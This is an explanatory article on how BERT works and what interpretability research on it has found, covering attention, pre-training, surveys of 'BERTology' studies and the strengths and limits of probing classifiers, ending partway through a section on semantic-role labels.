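# What studies of BERT revealed about the knowledge in language models, and the case for similar surveys of dialogue models

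## What is BERT, and why did researchers study its inner workings?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model, a neural network that computes how probable a word is given the text around it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced it in the paper *BERT* (2018). It is mainly used to turn each word in a passage into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the whole passage, rather than to write text. Other software then uses these vectors to judge whether a film review is favourable, pick out the names in a news story or find the answer to a question.

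*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) draws on more than 150 studies of BERT. Most of those studies examine a particular point between the input text and the model's prediction, so it helps to follow a sentence through the model.

### From words to vectors

BERT has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, which leaves out many rarer words. A program called a tokenizer splits those words into pieces that are in the vocabulary. In the sentence "the penguin is flightless", for example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Each whole word or piece counts as one token. The tokenizer split about 8% of the words in the text that *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) analysed.

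The method behind this vocabulary is older than BERT. It began as a way to segment Japanese and Korean for Google's speech recognition, according to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a vocabulary that starts as single characters. The algorithm repeatedly joins whichever two units most increase the likelihood of the training text under a simple language model, adding each result to the vocabulary until it reaches the chosen size. The procedure uses no grammatical rules, so a piece need not match a meaningful part of a word.

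The tokenizer also adds two special tokens. CLS (for "classification") goes at the front, and its final vector serves as a summary of the whole input in classification tasks. SEP (for "separator") goes at the end, and also between the two texts when the input is a pair, such as a question and a passage. The example now has seven tokens: CLS, "the", "penguin", "is", "flight", "##less", SEP.

Each token then receives an input vector, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or the second text. The position vector is necessary because the attention mechanism described below has no other information about word order.

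The seven vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in seven vectors and puts out seven new ones. Devlin and colleagues built BERT in two sizes. The base version has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The large version has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation, though papers on BERT often call it an embedding.

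BERT's layers add context to the vector that represents each word. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) uses the example of "bank". Older methods such as word2vec gave the word the same vector in "bank account" and "bank of the river". BERT also starts with the same vector for both, but each takes in information from the neighbouring words, so by the later layers the two vectors differ.

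### Attention

Information moves between tokens through attention. The design comes from the Transformer, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. Each layer has 12 attention heads in the base version of BERT, or 144 in all, and 16 in the large version.

A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence, including its own. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A high score means that the token will contribute more. The head then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 and takes the weighted sum of the values. For all tokens at once, the formula is

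Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key (64 in both sizes of BERT). Softmax is the step that produces the weights. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

Here is the calculation for three tokens, "penguin", "flight" and "##less", using invented vectors. The queries and keys have four entries, so √dₖ is 2, and the values have two to keep the sums short. The head is updating "flight", whose query is (2, 0, 1, 1).

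| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| penguin | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| flight | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |
| ##less | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |

The output for "flight" is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (1, 1) + 0.67 × (0, 1), or (0.33, 0.91). Two thirds of the weight falls on the piece that completes the word. In a real model, training adjusts the matrices that determine these weights so that the model predicts text better, and nobody chooses what each head does.

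The division by √dₖ is meant to help training. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push softmax towards putting nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this slows learning, because small changes to the parameters then barely alter the output. Even in this small example, leaving out the division would raise the weight on "##less" from 0.67 to 0.87.

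The layer joins the outputs of its heads and passes them through another learned matrix. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. After both the attention step and the feed-forward step, the layer adds the step's input to its output and rescales the sum, so a token's earlier representation carries forward unless the layer changes it. Attention weights describe only one of several operations in a layer, so they give at most a partial explanation of what the model does.

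### Training

BERT's training has two stages. The first, pre-training, needs only running text, without human labels. Devlin and colleagues pre-trained the model on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words), using two tasks at once.

The main task is to fill in hidden words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict each of them from the text on both sides. If the program picks "penguin" in "the penguin is flightless", it replaces the word with a special mask token 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time ("the apple is flightless"), and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. Some of the picked words are left unmasked because the mask token never appears in real use, and training the model to predict only at masks would do less to maintain good representations of ordinary words. At each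 picked position, an output step uses the final layer's vector to assign a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to make the original word more probable.

Hiding the word lets the model use the context on both sides of it. If "penguin" stayed visible, its neighbours would absorb information about it in the first layer and pass it back in the second, so the model could copy the answer.

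The second task is next-sentence prediction. The model receives two stretches of text and uses the final CLS vector to classify them as consecutive or not. The second stretch follows the first in half of the pairs and comes from elsewhere in the corpus in the rest. The finished model is right 97 to 98% of the time, which suggests that the task was rather easy.

Devlin and colleagues also tested how much each choice mattered by retraining the base model without it. Dropping next-sentence prediction lowered the score by 3.5 points on a task that matches questions with sentences, and by less than one point on the four other tasks they report. Also restricting the model to the words on the left had a much larger effect on two of the five tasks. Accuracy at recognising paraphrases fell from 86.5 to 77.5%, and the score for finding answers in a passage fell from 87.9 to 77.8. Adding a two-directional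 network on top raised the answer-finding score to 84.9 but did not improve paraphrase recognition.

Fine-tuning is the second stage. To turn BERT into a classifier of film reviews, for example, a researcher adds one small output layer on top of the CLS vector and continues training on labelled reviews, adjusting all of the model's parameters. Each task gets its own fine-tuned copy, so a study of one of these copies may be measuring what fine-tuning added.

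### Kinds of language model

BERT is a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words from the words before and after them. Autoregressive models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, learn to predict the next token from the preceding ones, so they can write text one token at a time. Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base the same size as the first GPT so that they could compare the two.

Inside the network, the difference is which tokens an attention head can use. An autoregressive model blocks attention to later positions. In the example above, "##less" comes after "flight", so its weight would drop to zero, and the weights on "penguin" and "flight" would be 0.27 and 0.73. The representation of "flight" could then contain no information about the ending that reverses its meaning.

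A base model has had only pre-training, while a dialogue model has also been trained to take turns with a user. Most of today's assistants are autoregressive base models that developers have trained further. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes the usual steps as training on human-written examples of good responses, often followed by reinforcement learning that rewards responses people are predicted to prefer. The original BERT is a base model and is not autoregressive, so applying findings about it to dialogue models raises two questions: whether they hold for autoregressive models, and whether they still hold after further training.

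### Why BERT drew so much study

Researchers studied BERT partly because they had access to it. In November 2018 Google released the code and the trained models, so anyone could download BERT and examine every number inside it. Not all language models were fully public at the time. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) compared what several models had stored about the world, but left out GPT-2 because the large version was not public and the small one did much worse at answering questions.

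BERT's size also affected what researchers could do with it. According to Devlin and Chang, fine-tuning takes a few hours on a single graphics processor. Running the model without training it takes less time, so university groups could do both. Each pre-training run, however, took four days, on 16 of Google's specialised chips for the base version and 64 for the large one. Rogers and colleagues name the computation needed for pre-training as a limit on the field. Few groups could retrain BERT with something left out and see what changed, so most studied the finished model and tried to work out what it contained.

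BERT's results needed explaining. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, BERT-large scored 80.5 where GPT had scored 72.8. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in Wikipedia passages, a combination of seven BERT models with some additional training data scored 93.2, against 91.2 for humans. The gains were large even where labelled data was scarce. On a GLUE task with only 2,500 training examples, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-large got 70.1% right and GPT 56.0%. A model seems unlikely to learn much English from 2,500 examples, so much of what BERT used must have come from pre-training.

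*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) describes two possibilities for what BERT learned in pre-training. The model might have learned the kind of abstractions linguists use, such as subject and object, or it might be relying on complex statistics about which words occur together. Either could explain its high scores. The difference matters in practice because a model that relies on word statistics could fail on sentences that combine familiar words in an unfamiliar way.

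Research on this question soon became known as BERTology, which *CxGBERT* (2020) describes as the study of how BERT works, what it captures and what it is capable of. Some people use the word more broadly. In lecture slides for a course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Iyyer uses it for the study of the inner workings of large Transformer language models "like BERT". The slides also point to a page of BERTology tools from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. The page has code for reading out a model's representations and attention weights.

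Early work relied mainly on three methods to find out what BERT had learned. In a fill-in-the-blank test, researchers hide a word in a chosen sentence, as in "Dante was born in ___", and treat the model's ranking of possible answers as evidence of what it has stored. Researchers also analyze attention weights to check whether particular heads link words that stand in a known relation, such as a verb and its object. This idea goes back to Vaswani and colleagues, who noticed such patterns in their translation model. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on BERT's representations, with BERT frozen, to see whether it can predict a property such as part of speech.

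## Which surveys of BERT research exist, and what did each one cover?

Hundreds of papers have used these methods, and most test a few features of language in a few models. Several surveys summarize the results, but they cover different models and rely on different kinds of evidence. Two surveys can therefore reach different conclusions about what language models know even if they agree on every individual study.

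### From recurrent networks to large language models

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) reviewed the field at about the time BERT appeared. It mostly covers studies of translation systems and recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. It also explains how this research began. Earlier language software relied on features that people had chosen, such as parts of speech, and researchers could at least in theory check how much weight the software gave each one. Neural networks turn text into output without being given these features, so researchers began looking for them inside the network.

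The survey sorts this work by method, kind of linguistic information, and part of the network studied. It also covers visualisation, purpose-built test sets, inputs altered to make a model fail, and attempts to explain individual predictions.

Belinkov and Glass criticise the field for mostly measuring correlation. In one translation study they discuss, a classifier could tell the tense of a sentence from the network's internal vectors about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the translations had the correct tense. Some of the information in the vectors apparently never reached the output. Researchers can test this more directly with an intervention, in which they change something inside the network and measure the effect on its output. The survey's example is a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who adjusted a recurrent network's internal state partway through a sentence and found that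 the network then matched verbs with their subjects more accurately.

The first survey devoted to BERT was the primer by Rogers and colleagues. Its first version covered over 40 studies, and its final version, about two years after BERT's release, covered over 150. It starts with what BERT knows about grammar, meaning and the world, then discusses where in the network that knowledge might be. Rogers and colleagues also compare changes to BERT's design and training. They report that the number of layers matters more than the number of attention heads, and that dropping next-sentence prediction does no harm or helps slightly. The primer also covers compressed versions of BERT. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than BERT-base and keeps 96% of its average score on the tasks TinyBERT's developers tried.

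By 2023 much of the research had moved to large autoregressive models, which people often use without fine-tuning. Chang and Bergen review over 250 studies of English models, both masked and autoregressive, and consider only the text the models generate and the probabilities they assign. They cover a wider range of topics than the BERT primer, including reasoning, memorised text, social bias and political leanings. They exclude models fine-tuned for a particular task, because fine-tuning can teach a model shortcuts that work only on its training data and can make it lose some of its knowledge of grammar.

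*Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 160 papers that examine the inside of a model. It excludes papers that used only the model's output or its last layer. It also covers only unmodified base models, which rules out chat models. Of the papers, 113 deal with syntax, 82 with meaning and 38 with the structure of words (a paper can count more than once). Only six deal with discourse, the way sentences connect, and one with pragmatics, the way context affects what a speaker means.

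*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) covers only syntax but does not restrict the method, so it includes tests of outputs, probes and studies of a model's internal mechanisms. Its database covers 337 articles from the period up to 31 July 2025. It holds 3,074 individual results, each for a particular model, language and grammatical phenomenon.

| Survey | Year | Studies | Models | Languages | Methods admitted | How papers were chosen |
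|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Glass | 2018 | Listed in online tables | Mostly recurrent networks and translation systems | Several | Internal and behavioural | Narrative review, arranged by theme |
| Rogers and colleagues | 2020 | Over 150 (first version over 40) | BERT and its variants | Mainly English | Internal and behavioural | No procedure given |
| Chang and Bergen | 2023 | Over 250 | Masked and autoregressive, without task-specific fine-tuning | English | Outputs only | Papers citing 271 starting papers, filtered by title and abstract |
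| López-Otal and colleagues | 2025 | 160 | Unmodified base models | Over 50 | Internal only | Keyword search, ranking, two annotators per paper |
| Graichen and colleagues | 2026 | 337 | Transformers, except those with a separate encoder and decoder | Any; accuracy scores for 113 | Internal and behavioural | Keyword search, plus references and citations of six earlier reviews |

### Narrative and systematic reviews

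In a narrative review, the authors choose the studies they consider relevant and describe the findings in prose. In a systematic review, they state how they searched, what they excluded and what they recorded about each study, so that others can check the result. They also report how many studies support each pattern.

The primer by Rogers and colleagues is a narrative review, so readers cannot tell which studies were missed or deliberately left out. But a narrative review can explain why studies disagree, which a count of studies for and against cannot. For example, three studies reached conflicting conclusions about which of BERT's layers hold information about short phrases, and Rogers and colleagues point out that each used a different set of tests.

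Chang and Bergen started their survey with 271 relevant papers, including most of those cited in the BERT primer, and collected the more than 15,000 papers that cited at least one of them. They narrowed these to about 1,500 by reading titles, then to about 400 by reading abstracts. They refined the survey's scope as they went, so another team following the same steps might end up with a different set.

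López-Otal and colleagues followed PRISMA, a set of guidelines for systematic reviews. Their selection went as follows:

1. A keyword search on Google Scholar for papers from 2018 to October 2024 returned about 5,580 hits.
2. They dropped every paper with fewer than three citations and set preprints aside. From the rest they took the 100 that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant in each full year, and 85 for the ten months of 2024, which made 685.
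3. They kept a preprint only if it had also appeared in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, and ranked in the top hundred for its year. This added 191 papers, for a total of 876.
4. Six annotators divided up the 876 papers, with two judging each one, mostly from its title and abstract. They had to decide whether it dealt with linguistic knowledge in the internal structures of a pre-trained model. This left 277 papers.
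5. A full reading removed the papers that turned out to be unsuitable and left 160.

In the fourth step, the two annotators often disagreed. López-Otal and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.56 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. As an invented example, suppose two annotators would agree on half of the papers by guessing and actually agree on 78%. Kappa is then (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.56, which is "moderate" agreement by a common convention. A third annotator settled the papers where one said yes and the other no, or where both were unsure, so every paper got a decision. Still, the low kappa suggests that even people who work in the field are unsure of its boundary, and that six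 other annotators might have kept a noticeably different set of papers.

The survey's search terms included "BERT" and "transformer" but no other model by name, which probably favoured papers on BERT. The survey also took a fixed number of papers per year, so readers can learn little from it about whether the field was growing or shrinking.

Graichen and colleagues began with a wider search. They combined a keyword search with the six earlier reviews on the subject, including those by Chang and Bergen and by López-Otal and colleagues. They went through the 263 works that these reviews cite, some of the works cited in those, and most of the papers that cite the reviews, which gave them 636 candidates. They then excluded studies of other kinds of network, studies that did not test syntax, papers without experiments, blog posts and theses, but allowed preprints. This left 337 articles.

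For each article they recorded up to 32 items, such as the models, the languages and the type of method. They filled in 28 of these by hand and used the AI tools NotebookLM and ChatGPT to help with the other four. They then checked every entry for two of those four items. For the other two, they checked a random sample of 50 papers and found that the AI-assisted entries were 97% and 93% accurate.

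They did not measure agreement between annotators because, they said, they were extracting stated facts and not making judgements. This is convincing for the name of a model, but less so for the part of the network where a probe works best, since they call the line between "middle" and "upper" layers somewhat subjective.

In their 2026 review, Graichen and colleagues list the 2025 survey among earlier narrative reviews, although it has "a systematic review" in its title and both reviews cite the same guidelines. The clearest difference between the two is that the 2026 review also records individual results, such as accuracy scores, and analyses them statistically.

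### Which models, languages and methods researchers have studied

BERT is the most studied model in the field. Graichen and colleagues found that it accounts for 30% of the results in their database, or 58% with its variants. These percentages seem to come from a tally of 609 entries that counts each model once per study. If so, around 183 of the 337 articles tested BERT itself, slightly more than half. In the 2025 survey, 122 of 160 papers (76%) tested BERT, though this count includes versions trained on a single language other than English.

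BERT's early release and modest size are part of the reason. López-Otal and colleagues add that methods for looking inside a model now take too much computing power to use on many newer models, and that some companies do not release their models. The researchers found no studies meeting their criteria on Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models.

Research on syntax has since moved towards autoregressive models, but comparisons with BERT remain rare. According to Graichen and colleagues, 59% of studies test only models that read in both directions, 28% test only autoregressive models, and 13% test both. When results for BERT and a GPT model differ, they usually come from different studies with different test sentences, so it is hard to tell whether the models or the tests explain the difference.

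English is almost as dominant in this research as BERT. In the 2026 review, 69% of articles test only English and 91% include it. Similarly, 103 of the 160 papers in the 2025 survey (64%) study only English models and 145 (91%) include English. Both teams searched in English, and López-Otal and colleagues considered only papers written in English, so they may have missed some work on other languages. That seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

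Most articles in the 2026 database are also narrow, with 62% dealing with a single category of syntax, such as agreement or word order. Only 42 studies used a standard benchmark, and 29 of those used BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical English sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical. Researchers who build their own tests can study whatever interests them, but their scores are hard to compare with anyone else's.

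Probes have been the usual way to look inside a model. López-Otal and colleagues give two different counts of the papers that use them, 117 and 122, each about three quarters of the total. In 58 papers, some of which also use probes, researchers examine parts of the model directly, such as attention weights or single neurons. The 2026 review also covers studies that test a model's outputs, and 147 of its 337 articles (44%) use probes.

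Graichen and colleagues found interventions in just 19% of studies, while the rest only observe the model. There is therefore more causal evidence than when Belinkov and Glass pointed out the lack of it in 2018, but for most findings about BERT, the published evidence shows that the model contains the information without showing whether or how the model uses it.

The number of probing studies of BERT-type models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues suggest that researchers had become more aware of the method's limits, and point to an influential critique that Belinkov published in 2022. That may well have contributed, but the total number of studies on syntax also declined after 2022 and interest shifted to autoregressive models, so some fall was likely anyway. The review also classifies a paper as "mechanistic" if it combines a probe with a study of the model's internal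 workings, so some probing after 2022 may be counted under that heading.

### What the counts cannot show

A count of which models people have studied is fairly reliable, but a count of how many studies found something can mislead, because researchers tend to publish successes more often than failures. In the 2026 review, 85% of the studies that used probes report recovering grammatical information, but this figure is not an estimate of how often models have a given piece of knowledge. Suppose 100 teams look for some piece of grammatical knowledge in a model and 50 find it. If all 50 publish but only 10 of the other teams do, 50 of the 60 published papers (83%) will report success, although the true rate is 50%. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and still conclude that models encode a good deal of syntax, which is reasonable because many of the studies would have to be wrong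 for that conclusion to fail.

Counting studies also gives each one the same weight. Graichen and colleagues had hoped to combine the findings about internal mechanisms in more detail, but when they divided the studies by method and grammatical phenomenon, the groups were too small and varied to compare. They instead recorded whether each team claimed to have found evidence of syntactic knowledge. A paper that tests one construction in one model therefore counts as much as a paper that tests ten constructions in five models, and two teams with the same data could be counted on opposite sides if one was more cautious in its claims.

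Another problem is that pooled accuracy scores measure unlike things. The review combines more than 1,500 scores from 76 studies. Its "agreement" category includes easy cases, such as "that chair" versus "that chairs", as well as languages in which a verb must match a distant object. One study, by Jumelet and colleagues, supplies 77% of the data points in this category, so the average depends heavily on how they built their test.

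Graichen and colleagues used a regression that gives each study and each model its own baseline, which can account for a study whose sentences are easy throughout. This works best when a study tests several phenomena, because the regression can then compare them on similar material. Most studies test only one. High scores in such a study could mean either that the phenomenon is easy for models or that the researchers wrote easy sentences, and the regression has little information to tell which. Incomplete reporting makes this worse, because 14 of the 25 papers with BLiMP scores give only an overall average.

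The surveys are also not independent of one another. Chang and Bergen began with papers from the BERT primer, and Graichen and colleagues began partly with papers from Chang and Bergen and from López-Otal and colleagues. When two of these surveys report the same finding about what BERT knows, both may be relying on the same experiments.

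## How does a probe work, and when can its score be trusted?

Most studies that look inside BERT use probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a frozen model's vectors to predict a property of the text. Much of what people claim about BERT's knowledge therefore depends on this method. The procedure is simple, but its scores are hard to interpret because a classifier with enough training data may learn the property by itself, leaving the model's contribution unclear.

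### The procedure

The usual test case for probes is part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. The correct label depends partly on context. For example, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music".

1. Researchers take text that people have already tagged. Many use the Penn Treebank, a collection of English news text with 45 tags, whose usual training portion has 39,832 sentences and about 950,000 tokens.
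2. They run each sentence through the frozen model and save the vector for every word at every layer. If BERT's tokenizer has split a word, they average the vectors of its pieces or keep only the first.
3. They train a classifier to predict the tag from one layer's vectors. The vector is the classifier's only input, and training leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. They measure the classifier's accuracy on words in new sentences.
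5. They repeat the last two steps for the other layers and for some baselines.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector h by a matrix A, adds a vector b, and converts the result into a probability for each tag:

p(tag | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

With 45 tags and BERT-base's vectors of 768 numbers, A has 34,560 weights. The main alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more layers of hidden units between the vector and the tags. An MLP with one layer of 1,000 hidden units would have 813,000 weights here, which gives it far more capacity to learn the task by itself.

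New test sentences do not fully solve this problem, because most of their words also appear in the training sentences. If "penguin" was tagged as a noun in training, a probe can tag it correctly in a new sentence just by having memorised the tag for that word.

### Baselines

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a score of 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the task. The easiest baseline to beat always guesses the most common tag. A harder one is the same probe trained on static word vectors, which don't change with context. Researchers take the upper limit from human accuracy or from a system built specifically for the task.

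Much of the work on baselines used ELMo, a language model from the same year as BERT. ELMo has two recurrent layers on top of static word vectors. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) found that a probe tagged 93.7% of words correctly from the static vectors and 97.5% from the first recurrent layer, so context added less than four points.

Researchers can also compare the model with an untrained one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) passed ELMo's static vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe scored 96.3% on the network's output, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. The random network has learned no grammar, so the score must come from the static vectors, the information the network mixes in from neighbouring words, and the probe's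 own training.

With scores this high, it helps to compare error rates. ELMo's first layer has an error rate of 2.8%, a real improvement of about a quarter over the random network's 3.7%. The second layer barely beats the random network, so judging by accuracy alone, it seems to contain almost no additional information about parts of speech.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it labels that the model could not have learned. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag and use that tag wherever the word occurs. "Penguin" might always count as a verb, and "is" as an adjective. If C(x) is the random tag for word x, the correct answer for a sentence is

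f(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T))

In a control task, the tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word from its vector and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

These are Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
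|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are about equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP can also memorise nearly all the random ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises many of them. Hewitt and Liang also tried dropout, a common way to constrain a network by randomly switching off parts of it during training, but it did not reliably make the MLPs more selective. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

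Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. A linear probe's selectivity is 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, 26.0 on the first, and 20.6 on the random network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer's vectors, which helps a probe guess their tags. The second layer may encode much more about parts of speech than its small lead in accuracy over the random network suggests.

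A less selective probe is sometimes the better choice. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. The linear-style probe got 89.0% right and the large MLP 92.3%, although the MLP scored even higher on the control task (93.0%). Some information about sentence structure may be present in a form the simpler probe cannot use.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to penalising memorisation at all. People also have to memorise words to learn a language, and a probe that memorises badly may miss something the model contains. This is a good argument against choosing a probe only for its selectivity, but a weaker one against using control tasks to warn that a high score might come from the probe itself.

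A later result suggests that accuracy on control tasks may depend partly on the model, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It got 74.48% of random tags right, 19.80 points below its score on real tags, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. One possible explanation is that a probe needs to identify a word to recall its random tag, and the model's vectors help it do so.

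### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe does after training, but not how hard it was to achieve that performance. Voita and Titov measure both. They imagine a sender who has the vectors and the tags, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender has to transmit the tags in as few bits as possible, and needs fewer bits when the tags are easier to predict from the vectors.

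In the version they call online coding, the sender transmits the tags in blocks. The first block goes without any prediction, at log₂ K bits per tag, where K is the number of possible tags. Both sides then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one. A tag to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions are cheap. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. The total is

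L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1 | its vectors)

where t₁ is the number of tags in the first block, pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks, and the sum covers every block after the first.

This invented example has eight words and four possible tags. One model's vectors are clearly related to the tags, and another's are more weakly related. Each probability is the one the probe gives to a word's correct tag.

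| Words | Probability, clear pattern | Bits | Probability, weak pattern | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No probe yet | 4.0 | No probe yet | 4.0 |
| 3–4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Total | | 6.6 | | 12.0 |

Sending all eight tags without a probe would take 16 bits. Both probes might be equally accurate after training on all eight words, but the first needs fewer examples, so its code is shorter.

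In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data, and the blocks then grew until they covered all of it. On ELMo's static vectors, an MLP was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which wrongly suggests that the vectors encode random tags better. The code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits), as it should be. When Voita and Titov tried ten sizes of MLP, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times and code length never did.

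Code length also varied less than accuracy between training runs. With one random starting point, the probe's accuracy was 97.48% on ELMo's first layer and 97.31% on its second; with another, it was 97.38% on the first and 97.48% on the second. The code for the first layer was consistently shorter.

A second method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe itself, gave similar results. It also removes hidden units that the probe does not need. On ELMo's first layer, the probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. It kept 272 and 260 units for random tags but only 55 and 35 for real ones, so the real tags needed a much simpler rule.

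Description length still depends on the choice of probe and data, as Belinkov points out. It is most useful for comparing two layers, models or tasks under the same conditions.

### Can a vector contain more than the sentence?

Pimentel and colleagues question what probes are meant to find. They treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, the amount by which knowing a vector reduces uncertainty about a label:

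I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the label and R is the vector. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. In the English data, a word's part of speech starts with 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe on the multilingual version of BERT reduces that to 0.23 bits, so the vectors provide at least 3.38 bits of information, and a better probe might extract more.

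On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the information in the vector. A probe can then both learn the task and find that information, so researchers don't have to decide which it did.

Their argument goes further. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, and processing data cannot add information about a label. If different sentences always produce different vectors, which is very likely, then one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so no information has been lost either. For a sentence S,

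I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original text. The same would be true of many untrained networks, so researchers using a perfect probe would learn about the language but nothing about the model.

The usual reply is that BERT may make the information easier to extract. An encrypted sentence contains the same information as the original, but it is useless to a reader without the key. BERT's later layers also have limited computing power, so whether they can use information depends on its form. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation and recommend that researchers define ease of extraction more precisely. Description length is one way to do so. Belinkov cites some evidence that this measure is relevant to models' behaviour. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that models were more likely to make predictions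 consistent with a property when description length showed it was easier to extract.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also support the reply. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which produces static word vectors, in 11 languages. In theory, BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information about parts of speech as static ones. But the probes extracted more from BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish they extracted 0.13 bits less. The researchers attribute the negative results to limited training data. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT did better in all 11 languages, though by at most about 12%. Part-of-speech tagging therefore seems a poor test of what BERT gains from context.

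### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A probe can fail because the information is in a form the probe cannot use, because it has too few training examples, or because the researchers combined the vectors badly. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021), Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar give an example of the last problem. They averaged all the vectors in a sentence except the CLS token's, and trained a probe to predict the number of words in the sentence from the average. Accuracy fell from 91% at BERT's first layer to 44% at its last.

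The researchers found that in BERT's later layers, the vectors for full stops and SEP tokens, which come at the end of a sentence, still varied with their position. Averaging had mixed these vectors with many others that contained little information about position, so BERT could seem to lose track of it. The evidence comes from plots and from estimates of each token's influence on the probe, so it does not establish how much information about position was left.

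Mohebbi and colleagues also left out a test of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural because they found many wrong labels in the data. Bad labels can make a probe look worse than it is.

### How the choice of labels changes the result

Researchers must also choose a linguistic formalism, a system for describing the property they are probing for. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) tested the effect of this choice using semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. In "John gave Mary a book", John is the giver, Mary is the recipient and the book is the thing given. These roles stay the same in "Mary was given a book by John".

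The researchers used three systems for labeling roles. PropBank numbers the roles and stays close to grammar. VerbNet has about 30 general roles, such as Agent and Instrument. FrameNet has specific roles for each kind of situation, such as Buyer and Seller. They had all three sets of labels for the same English text, so differences in the text could not explain the results.

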